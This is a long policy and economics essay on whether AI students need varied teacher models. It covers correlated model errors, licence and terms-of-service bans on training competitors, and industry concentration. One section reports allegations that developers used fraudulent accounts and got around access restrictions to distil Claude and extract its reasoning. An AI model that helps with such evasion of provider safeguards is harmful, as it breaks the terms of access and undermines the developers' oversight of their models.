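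A different measure worked better. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of responses through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and adjusted for how often each character appeared. The score for shared mistakes was 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. A developer that wants teacher models with different errors can therefore learn something from how they write, but not from whether they express the same ideas.

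### Whether a less similar teacher is better

Goel and colleagues tested whether a student model gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. They repeated the weak-to-strong experiment, in which a large model learns from a smaller one's labels, on 15 language tasks. The four teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the three students had 7 to 9 billion. The students averaged 75.1% before learning from the teachers and 82.5% afterward. The teachers, which had already trained on correct answers to each task, averaged 79.2%.

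Students gained more on tasks where their answers had been less like the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this is because a student that performs well below its teacher both differs more from it and has more to learn. When Goel and colleagues controlled for this performance gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

To see what the students had learned, Goel and colleagues also trained them directly on correct answers. They looked at questions that these directly trained students got wrong but the small teachers got right. Students taught by the small teachers answered 42% of these questions correctly. Goel and colleagues conclude that the teachers passed on knowledge the students lacked, though some of the 42% could come from chance differences between training runs.

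This is the most direct evidence that differences between teacher and student help. It supports step 1 of the argument more than step 3, because the useful differences didn't have to come from separate developers. A single company can easily make a teacher differ from a student by training the teacher on the task. The experiment also compared tasks on which a given teacher and student were more or less alike. It didn't make a teacher less similar while keeping everything else the same, and Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation.

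Similarity between models also biases how they judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore reduces this bias only if the judge makes different mistakes from the model it judges.

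### Why models make the same mistakes

One proposed cause of the similarity between developers' models is that they train on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. This is plausible, since in the experiments by Vu and colleagues, two models trained on the same books became more alike even without exchanging any text. If shared data is the main cause, another developer that uses the same web pages will add little variety, but an existing developer could add some by finding new data.

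Similar methods could also make models alike. Nearly all developers use the transformer architecture, train models to predict the next token and then fine-tune them in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that fine-tuning contributes. They also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more varied. But when Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models to judge responses, the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That kind of training doesn't by itself explain the high correlation among leading models, at least at this small scale.

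Training on each other's outputs may also have made developers' models more alike. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data as a possible cause but say that the companies' secrecy makes it hard to tell. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Web data alone is unlikely to produce such a close match. If training on each other's outputs is an important cause, then the practice meant to exploit the variety among models also reduces it, as the experiments with repeated exchange suggested.

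The most benign explanation for the similarity is that models are all getting closer to the truth. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that the internal representations of more capable models are converging. This would explain why models agree on right answers, but not why they agree on wrong ones. Question difficulty seems to explain little of the agreement on wrong answers, even if good models miss only the hardest questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among leading models stayed at about 0.47 on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety data.

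Mistakes in the answer key could matter more. If every model gives the right answer and the key is wrong, the study records a shared error. Suppose the key to a two-option test is wrong on 3% of the questions, and three models get all of those questions right. If each model has a recorded error rate of 8% and its real errors are independent, the mistakes in the key alone produce an error correlation of about 0.36.

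Hossain and colleagues tested whether wrong labels affected the correlation by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran this test on the small models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels have little effect. Among the leading models, some of the apparent agreement on wrong answers may be agreement on right answers that were mislabeled as wrong, which would do no harm.

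## Whether developers can train on each other's outputs

A developer can use rivals' models as teachers, however much they differ, only if it can get their outputs and train on them. Step 4 of the argument assumes that it can. Developers do get plenty of text written by other companies' models, but the companies that sell access to the most capable models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

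### How outputs reach other developers

Developers have the least control over their models' text once it is on the public web. People post chatbots' answers online, and other companies collect those pages as training data. A company that finds such text on a website may never have accepted the terms of the developer whose model wrote it. But it gets only the answers people chose to post, usually with no sign of which model wrote them, and it can't choose the questions or request 64 answers to each one.

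Some of this text is also becoming harder to collect. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) describes how X restricted the use of its posts for AI training and Reddit made $60 million deals with OpenAI and Google for access to its users' posts.

Paid access to a rival's model gives a developer much more control. The developer can send millions of questions it chooses, have the rival's model grade the outputs of the model it is training, and switch to a newer model when one comes out. But it usually gets only text, without the token probabilities, and the seller can cut off access.

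Open-weight models avoid both drawbacks, because anyone who has downloaded one can see its probabilities and keep running it, whatever its developer later decides. Ma and colleagues used open-weight models from both Alibaba and OpenAI.

Licences for open-weight models differ on whether developers can use the outputs to train other models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't forbid training competing models, and Alibaba used the same licence for its Qwen3 open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve other large language models. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but required anyone distributing a model trained on Llama's outputs to start the model's name with "Llama". Companies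 that already had more than 700 million monthly users, including some of Meta's largest rivals, needed separate permission to use Llama 3.1 at all.

Companies can also license data or work together. The deals Radsch describes mostly cover material that people produced, and they don't give one AI developer the right to train on another's model. A closer example is the partnership between SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. According to Fortune (2026), the two had been training a model together for months when SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June.

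### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to individual users, prohibit "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar rule for businesses, but allows for a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older version of the agreement, had two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell the models, and they could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

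Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". This is broader than OpenAI's rule because it covers competing products as well as models. The terms also prohibit customers from helping anyone else do these things. Both companies' business terms give customers ownership of the outputs, but customers still may not use those outputs to train a competing model.

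Other leading developers have similar rules. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes xAI's terms as similar to its own. Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google also treats training a competitor on its models' outputs as a breach of contract. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

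These rules are hard to enforce, because a company can't see what a customer does with its model's answers and has to guess from the pattern of requests. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules, and it can end any customer's contract with 30 days' notice. A claim for damages might recover little, because Anthropic's terms appear to exclude lost profits and limit a customer's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that had saved months of research might consider a year's fees worth paying. Anthropic could still seek an order to make the customer stop.

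### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after it released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House select committee on China a memo that accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claims that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

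DeepSeek has acknowledged much less than this. It reported that its web data contained OpenAI's answers, but said it hadn't deliberately trained R1's base model on synthetic data. Mahmood, a policy researcher who testified to the same committee in April 2026, said DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1, and added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve the model. Mahmood's account goes further than DeepSeek's acknowledgement, because a company can pick up a rival's answers from the web without trying to collect them.

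On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training models on Claude's outputs. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This would also have broken Anthropic's regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | What they sought |
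|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Its post describes this evidence but omits the records an outsider would need to check it. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax cared a great deal about training on outputs from the best model available.

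Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that it is unclear how much this has helped them. Distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model, and she doubts that it is the main reason Chinese developers have kept close behind American ones. Anthropic, however, claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges isn't enough to determine how much distillation helped. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 would be 30 times the 5,000 solutions that Yang and colleagues gave each student, but their experiments also showed that a very capable model can be a poor teacher for a particular student.

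Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which let Claude serve as the judge in reinforcement learning. This is especially relevant to Clark's question because, on tasks without a verifier, another developer's model may help most as a judge.

### Disputes between American developers

Elon Musk made the clearest admission by a leading developer when he testified in 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* reports that Musk first said AI companies generally did this, then answered "Partly" when asked whether that meant yes.

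Musk's testimony about xAI is good evidence that one leading American developer has trained on another's outputs. It doesn't show how many outputs xAI used or whether they improved its models. His claim about other companies is weaker evidence because he had an interest in making the practice seem normal. However, *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that many people in the industry had already assumed American developers trained on each other's outputs.

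OpenAI cited the testimony on 28 August 2026, when it announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor earlier that month, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because xAI had violated them and Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI. It proposed to end access on 12 November and said it would not provide new models before then.

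OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of training on its outputs. It also had a commercial reason to act, because its own programming tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turns access to models into "a competitive instrument". Cursor's users can still use supported OpenAI models in the tool through their own accounts. But the decision shows how quickly a company can lose access to a teacher model, since Cursor got 76 days' notice after working with OpenAI for nearly four years.

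### How the US government responded

The US government has focused its response on foreign companies. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that foreign companies could release products that seem to perform comparably on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately remove security protections. The House select committee on China and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony on the subject that month.

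Some of this concern is about US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes distillation as a way around those restrictions. Anthropic makes a similar argument, but adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

Toner recommended measures that would also help against other threats, such as sharing information about attacks and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. She warned that stricter controls could block legitimate customers and make American companies less competitive. She described distillation by academics as common and largely accepted, as long as they aren't building commercial competitors. These points don't settle whether one American developer should be able to train on another's outputs.

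### Rivals get weaker teachers

Even a developer with permission to train on a rival's outputs would usually have worse training material than the rival has. Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so a model trained on those outputs learns from the answers without the full reasoning that led to them.

If a problem takes ten steps and a student model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). A full solution gives the student an example of every step, whereas the final answer alone doesn't show where it went wrong. Abreu and colleagues' student also combined facts much better when it could write down the intermediate fact.

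A final answer is still useful as an answer key. In 16 attempts at the problem, the student has about an 84% chance of getting it right at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^{16} \approx 0.84$$

A developer that sees only a rival's final answers could have its own model attempt the same problems, then train it on the attempts that match those answers. Hiding the reasoning therefore slows a competitor down without making the outputs useless. But the model would also learn any mistakes in the rival's answers, and the method works only when answers are easy to compare.

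Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to extract Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly did this by asking Claude for the steps behind answers that were already complete. A model's response to such a request may be helpful without accurately describing how it reached the answer. Anthropic says it now tries to detect these requests and is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. If it succeeds, rivals' models will learn even less from paid access to Claude.

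Developers can also choose not to release their best models. Toner told the Senate that developers increasingly use their own models in their work, including some they haven't released. OpenAI can query the unreleased model behind its October mathematics results as much as it likes, while its rivals have only what OpenAI chose to publish.

A weaker teacher is less useful even if its mistakes are completely different. Suppose a developer's internal model is right on 85% of questions. A rival has an equally good internal model but sells access only to one that is right on 75%, and all the models make independent mistakes. Mixing in answers from the rival's internal model would help if the developer could choose the right answer in more than half of the cases where only one model was right. With the public model, the developer would have to choose correctly more than 65% of the time:

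$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 0.65$$

Researchers measured how similar rivals' models are by testing models available to outsiders, so the results may provide little information about the unreleased models that a leading developer would most like to learn from.

### Protecting investment or protecting incumbents

Developers defend the bans partly by arguing that competitors shouldn't be able to use a developer's own investment against it. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model* argues that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using Anthropic's infrastructure and spending to do it. The argument also has some force for anyone who wants many developers, because if copying a new model were cheap and easy, fewer companies might pay to develop one, leaving fewer original models to learn from.

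Anthropic also argues that a model trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safeguards, and that Anthropic won't be able to monitor how people use it. Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments partly support this, but training on human answers could weaken safeguards too, so the problem isn't specific to copying a rival. A responsible developer could also add its own safeguards.

Critics reply that the companies imposing these bans built their models from other people's work. *They Train on You*, a blog post, calls training data "a commons" and objects that companies treat training on the whole internet as normal but call training on Claude's outputs an attack. The post is less fair when it suggests that companies can train on customers' conversations unless the customers opt out, because Anthropic's commercial terms bar the company from training on business customers' content.

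Radsch argues more broadly that market power in AI increasingly comes from deciding who can use data, for what purpose and on what conditions, and that large companies can combine control over several kinds of data, including synthetic data. On this view, a leading company's ban on using its outputs to train competing models helps it stay ahead even if other companies also have good models.

She also cites the counterargument that companies can often replace one source of data with another. This applies quite well to models used as teachers. If most leading models make the same mistakes, a developer that loses access to one rival's outputs loses little variety, though it may still lose a very good teacher. Models that train on each other's outputs also become more alike, so effective bans might preserve some of the variety that would make sharing worthwhile.

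The legal scholar Peter Lee has proposed reforms that would make synthetic data more widely available. Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, argues that the law should encourage people to produce good synthetic data, disclose the data and how they made it, and give more people the means to use and produce it. He is worried about growing concentration in the AI industry and wants start-ups to be able to generate synthetic data as well as obtain it. His main proposals are:

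- more federal support for open-source synthetic data, through research funding and policy directives;
- stronger disclosure rules for patents, including a revived duty to reveal the best known way of carrying out an invention;
- broad exceptions to trade secret law, so that people can share data and move between employers more easily;
- a robust fair use exception in copyright law for working out how software that generates synthetic data operates.

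Public funding would do most for step 4, because it could pay for shared datasets that any developer could use. Toner notes that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets improperly, so broader exceptions to trade secret law could also matter by weakening such a claim. The copyright proposal would probably do less, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their customers by contract and both forbid reverse engineering. A copyright exception wouldn't necessarily release customers from those terms.

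### Who can combine many developers' outputs

Academic researchers and companies whose models don't compete with those of the leading developers have the most freedom to train on outputs from several of them, but they are the least likely to be building a superintelligent system. Other companies can combine several models' answers in a product for their customers, as long as they don't use those answers to train a competing model.

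Competing developers can still train on the outputs of open-weight models with permissive licences. They can do this across company and national borders, and many projects in this field have done so. It helps lagging developers most, because the best open-weight models generally trail the best proprietary ones. A leading developer may find few open models better than its own models, although training on a weaker model's outputs could still correct some of their mistakes.

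A company willing to break the rules could train on a wider range of models, at the risk of losing access to them. Buying another developer is a lawful alternative, but it reduces the number of independent developers. It can also lead a rival to withdraw its models, as happened when SpaceX bought Cursor.

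## What a need for variety would do to the number of developers

Even if student models need varied teachers in order to surpass them, many developers might still achieve less than a single developer would, because each has to train its own model with money and computing power that could have gone into one larger model. The number of developers also depends on economic forces that have little to do with what student models need.

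### The price of splitting a budget

A simple model with purely illustrative numbers gives a sense of the price. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody could predict every word, and the rest is reducible. Suppose the reducible part depends on the amount of training computation $C$ as follows:

$$L_{\text{reducible}} \propto C^{-0.05}$$

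If $n$ developers share a fixed amount of computing power equally, each one's reducible loss is $n^{0.05}$ times a lone developer's:

| Developers | Share of computing power | Increase in each model's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 7.2% |
| 16 | 1/16 | 14.9% |

With four developers, variety has to make up for a loss about 7% higher before the split is worthwhile. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the computation used to train leading models grew about 4.1 times a year over 15 years. At that pace, a developer with a quarter of the budget is about a year behind one with the whole budget, even though its loss is only about 7% higher.

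Splitting the whole budget among the teachers also leaves no computing power for training the student. If half the budget goes to the student, each of four teachers gets an eighth, and its reducible loss is about 11% higher than that of a lone model trained on the full budget. The student's smaller budget makes its reducible loss 3.5% higher than the lone model's, and it has to make up that difference by learning from four weaker teachers.

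A single firm could make exactly the same split, and it has a cheaper option as well. It could put 80% of its computing power into one base model and 5% into each of four specialist copies. Each specialist would then have 85% of the budget behind it, and its reducible loss would be only 0.8% higher. (This treats computation as equally useful at every stage, which is a simplification.) The specialists would share the base model's mistakes, but separate developers would have to offer enough extra variety to justify the extra cost:

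$$V_{\text{separate}} - V_{\text{in-house}} > K_{\text{separate}} - K_{\text{in-house}}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the variety and $K$ is the cost of producing it, both as percentages of reducible loss. In this example, the right-hand side is about 6.4 points. If the firm trained four separate base models instead, its costs would match the separate developers' and only the variety would matter. So a need for variety favours separate firms only to the extent that one firm can't produce it itself.

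Private data is one kind of variety that a firm may be unable to produce, and independent judgement may be another. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that leading experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI. They argue that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make big bets, most of which will fail. A large firm could fund several approaches, but the same few executives would decide which ones to keep. That seems a real disadvantage, although the measurements of model similarity don't show how much having the same decision-makers affects models' mistakes.

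The weakest assumption in the split-budget model is that the total budget is fixed. Four competing companies may together spend far more than a lone company would. If each spent as much as the lone company, none of their models would be worse than its model, and the cost of variety would be duplicated spending.

### Forces for concentration

Economists call an industry a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If $k(Q)$ is the cost of supplying a quantity $Q$, this means that

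$$k(Q_1 + Q_2) < k(Q_1) + k(Q_2)$$

AI development has some of the features that produce this. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. By contrast, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens from GPT-4o in 2024, a price probably close to its cost. A second developer has to pay for training again, while the first can spread that cost over more customers as it grows.

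One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread its cost over many industries. This could reduce variety, because a general model that does everything fairly well may displace specialized models that would have made different mistakes.

Costs are also rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for leading models grew about threefold a year. If the market stayed the same size, it could support fewer developers over time. But it is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

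Feedback from users is probably a weaker force. A popular model gives its developer more data about what people ask and how they respond, which can help improve the model and attract more users. But Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main reason models improve. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such feedback can even help firms that are behind, if the usefulness of extra data falls quickly enough.

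Customers' reluctance to switch may protect a leader more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), which models competition between an established developer and a newcomer, notes that a business that switches models may have to adapt its software, even if the two models do equally well on benchmarks. A small change in the wording of an instruction can alter which model does better, so instructions written for one model may not suit another.

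Privileged access to data also favours large companies. According to Radsch, Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms and can use data from one product to improve others. Website owners have little power to refuse Google their data, because many fear that blocking its AI crawlers would hurt their position in its search results. Licensed data is less of a problem so far. Radsch found that exclusive deals were extremely rare in the public information about licensing, and she thinks licensed data is unlikely to be decisive if that continues.

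Radsch also doubts that synthetic data will help newcomers catch up. To produce good synthetic data, a company needs a good model, and good models have depended on large amounts of data from people. This is a serious obstacle for a company that has to build its own teacher model, but it matters less if the company can use a good open-weight model that somebody else paid to train.

### The advantage of having collected data early

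A developer that copied much of the web before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 has a large collection of human-written text. A newcomer that copies the web today gets a mixture of human and AI-generated text and can't reliably separate the two. If repeated training on AI output damages models, the older collection should become more valuable as AI output makes up more of the web.

The newcomer will also have access to less of the web. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Radsch points out that large companies gathered vast amounts of unlicensed data while the law was unclear and can now negotiate licences on terms smaller companies can't get.

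This advantage has limits. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, still offers its older collections to anyone, so a private collection is valuable only for what the archive lacks. Old data also doesn't cover later events, so every developer needs new data. An established developer can add newer text to its clean old data, but a newcomer can do much the same with the public archive.

The public archive can increase variety by letting more companies enter, but if they all start with the same pages, their models will tend to have the same gaps. Private collections keep some companies out but make the models of those that remain more distinct.

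### Learning from an unreleased leader

A developer's unreleased models may eventually matter more than its data. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on its next model, partly because those models do more of the programming. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help, and its developer's lead would grow rapidly.

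Suppose a new version takes 12 months without help from AI. The leader's internal model speeds up the work by 20%, and the weaker model its rival uses speeds it up by 10%. The leader finishes in 10 months and the rival in about 10.9, so the lead grows by nearly a month with each version. The lead would grow faster if the difference between their models also widened. It could stop growing if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, because the leader would reach the harder problems first.

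The internal model can also teach its successor directly, with reasoning and token probabilities that the leader doesn't share with rivals.

A need for variety would weaken this loop. If a model's systematic mistakes carry over to its successors, a leading developer that trains only on its own models' output will eventually stop improving, however far ahead it is. But this helps rivals only if the leader can't correct those mistakes with a verifier, with different models of its own or with other developers' open-weight models. The leader has more ways to get variety than its rivals have to access its best model.

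### Why a monopoly may not form

Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive but argue that its cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare GPT-5's speculated training cost of about $1 billion with the more than $13 billion OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. A market that large can support several such models.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that developers just behind the leaders can follow them cheaply. They cite an estimate from researchers at Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million two years later. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in 2024. V3 was much better than the original GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the training so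 cheap, but reply that other developers can now build on that research.

Because loss falls only slowly as computing power grows, splitting a budget raises it fairly little, and a smaller developer can stay close to the leader. In the illustrative model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power has a reducible loss only 12% higher. Goldstein and Salib say that open models consistently match the best proprietary models about six months later, so a leader has only a short time to charge high prices.

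The early history of the industry supports them. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare models' responses. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

But a follower can keep prices low without adding much to the variety of teachers. If it succeeds by copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs, its model may make many of the same mistakes. It also doesn't advance the frontier while it is six months behind. Goldstein and Salib count only about four firms at the frontier. They think this may be close to the best number for innovation, since some market power rewards investment and followers limit how long that power lasts. They mainly argue that customers will have a choice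 of good models, which could be true even if only one or two companies ever produced new capabilities.

Goldstein and Salib have a separate reply to the argument about user data. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, and its success depends on the quality of the problems and practice environments that engineers build. Goldstein and Salib consider user data almost irrelevant to this, though they allow for exceptions. For example, a model learning to do an electrician's work might have to watch a person by video and direct their actions.

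If the claims about reinforcement learning are right, large companies lose one advantage, and much of the need for variety also disappears because a verifier can take the place of different teachers. Practice environments still cost money to build and run, so a rich company can afford more of them.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that AI products differ. Some customers may prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. That would help several companies survive, but it doesn't show that competition makes their models differ in useful ways.

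### Whether competition produces variety

Competition produces variety when it pays to be different. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied this with a mathematical model in which several people use AI tools to produce content. Content of type $k$ is worth $d_k$ to someone who is the only one producing it. If $C_k$ people produce it, each of them gets

$$\frac{d_k}{s(C_k)}$$

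where $s$ increases with the number of people. If $s(x) = x$, they share the value equally.

Raghavan's simplest example has two producers, who share the value equally, and two types of content, worth 3 and 2. A lone producer would always choose the first type. With a competitor who chooses the first type with probability $p$, choosing it too earns an average of $3(1 - p/2)$, and choosing the second earns $1 + p$. Neither choice is better when

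$$3\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) = 1 + p$$

which gives $p = 0.8$. Competition has therefore made each producer choose the less valuable type a fifth of the time. By the same method, three competitors would each choose the first type about 68% of the time, and the figure approaches 60% as the number of competitors grows.

The result is still less varied than it should be. Two independent producers would create the most value for society, an expected total of 3.8, if each chose the first type only 60% of the time. Under competition they choose it more often, which lowers the expected total to 3.6, because a producer who duplicates a rival's work takes half the rival's earnings and ignores that loss. A single owner could reach a total of 5 by using the tool until it had one of each type.

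Raghavan assumes that people using the same tool can change how varied its outputs are but can't change which ones it ranks highest. Under that assumption, people have a reason to use different tools, and developers have a reason to make them. He also had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. Which model did best depended on how much competition it faced, and his results suggest that models that do worse on their own would still attract some users.

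Real markets also sometimes reward companies for being different. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies using the same algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so the others have a reason to look further down the algorithm's list. The paper also argues that the makers of an algorithm that everyone uses can improve it by combining several models, which is close to the idea of one firm with internal variety.

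These markets reward new ideas, but a majority vote needs models that make different mistakes. A customer who asks how much of a medicine to take wants the right dose, and gains nothing if one model's wrong answer differs from the others'. Competition may therefore make models more varied in style and ideas without making their errors less correlated. Consistent with this, Tieman and Markou found that similarity in the meaning of models' open-ended answers didn't predict how often they made the same mistakes.

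Older research gives another reason for doubt. In 1952, the economist Peter Steiner argued that competing radio stations may all broadcast the most popular kind of programme, while a single owner would spread its stations over different tastes. Suppose 700 listeners want only pop music and 300 want only classical. If two competitors both play pop, each gets 350 listeners, which is more than the 300 it would get by switching to classical. A single owner of both stations would offer one of each and reach all 1,000. With three competitors, however, three pop stations would have only about 233 listeners each, so one of them would do better with classical.

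Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel tested the idea in a 2001 study of American radio mergers that followed a 1996 law allowing companies to own more stations in the same market. They found that the mergers reduced the entry of new stations but increased the number of programme formats relative to the number of stations, with some evidence that variety also increased in absolute terms. Radio listeners differ from student models learning from teacher models, but the study shows that fewer owners don't always mean less variety.

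AI developers may cluster for a similar reason if they all want to win the same comparisons. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) modelled developers that divide their investment among subjects such as mathematics and coding and try to beat each other's models. When the developers are equally good at turning investment into ability, competition can lead them to build models with the same strengths.

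Large differences between developers can keep their models different. In one example, two subjects count equally, and each developer has an advantage in a different one, where it gets four times as much ability as its rival from the same investment. Each then invests 1 unit in its better subject and nothing in the other. If both developers were equally good at both subjects, the same formulas would have each developer invest 1.25 units in each subject, and their models would have identical strengths.

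Different methods don't guarantee different strengths, though. In another example, one subject counts for 65% of the result, and the two developers both end up strong mainly in that subject, with almost identical profiles, even though they invest in completely different things. But Raman and colleagues compare only how good models are at each subject. Two developers that reach the same level by different methods could still make different mistakes, which is what matters for learning from both.

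Raman and colleagues studied data from two platforms where people compare or choose models. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept some of their particular strengths. The best models became closer in performance, and people spread their use across more developers. So competition hasn't made leading models interchangeable, although this evidence is about their strengths, not their errors.

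Useful variety also works like a public good. Suppose a developer could make its model's mistakes more distinctive by giving up 2% in performance, and three rivals would each gain 1% by training on that model's outputs. The field would gain overall, but the developer would lose. It could charge its rivals for the benefit, but most leading developers forbid competitors to train on their outputs instead of selling them that right. Competing developers therefore have little reason to produce variety that would help train each other's models.

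### Four possible outcomes

If students do need variety, the industry could develop in at least four ways.

The first possibility is *one firm with internal variety*. The firm would avoid duplicated training costs, and its specialist models could share probabilities and full reasoning. This outcome would be more likely if researchers found that a company could, at a reasonable cost, make its own models' errors differ from each other as much as the errors of rival companies' models do. So far, companies have shown that they can train and combine useful specialists, but not that this removes the base model's mistakes. A lone firm would also have nobody else to correct its misjudgements about which methods to pursue.

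*A few firms that exchange outputs* could correct more of those mistakes. This would work only if the firms let each other use their outputs, and if rivals' models added more useful variety than any of the firms could produce alone. The firms would also need new data or methods that created differences between their models faster than the exchange removed them. This outcome would look more likely if student models taught by several leading developers' models beat those taught by an equally expensive set of one developer's own models. Even then, a firm with a large lead might refuse to take part, because it would give away more than it received.

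*Many specialised developers* would make sense if the most useful differences came from local knowledge or private data that was hard to move, such as hospital records or expertise in a language with little text online. These developers could avoid much of the cost of splitting a budget by building on the same open-weight base model, though they would then share its mistakes. This outcome would be more likely if specialist models kept beating general models in their own fields as the general models improved. Multilingual experiments by Odumakinde and colleagues offer some support, since sending each prompt to a suitable teacher model helped most in languages with less training data. But a general developer can often hire specialists, license their data or train its own specialist model.

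In the fourth outcome, *a leader learns from everyone while sharing little*. The leader could train on permissively licensed models and public text while forbidding rivals to train on its outputs. A need for variety would then increase concentration, because the leader would use the variety supplied by smaller developers to improve a model that was already the best. This would be likely if weaker models could correct some of a stronger model's mistakes and the leader could tell when those corrections were right. The leader would still depend on other companies to keep releasing good models. If it took so many of their customers that they stopped, it would have to produce the variety itself.

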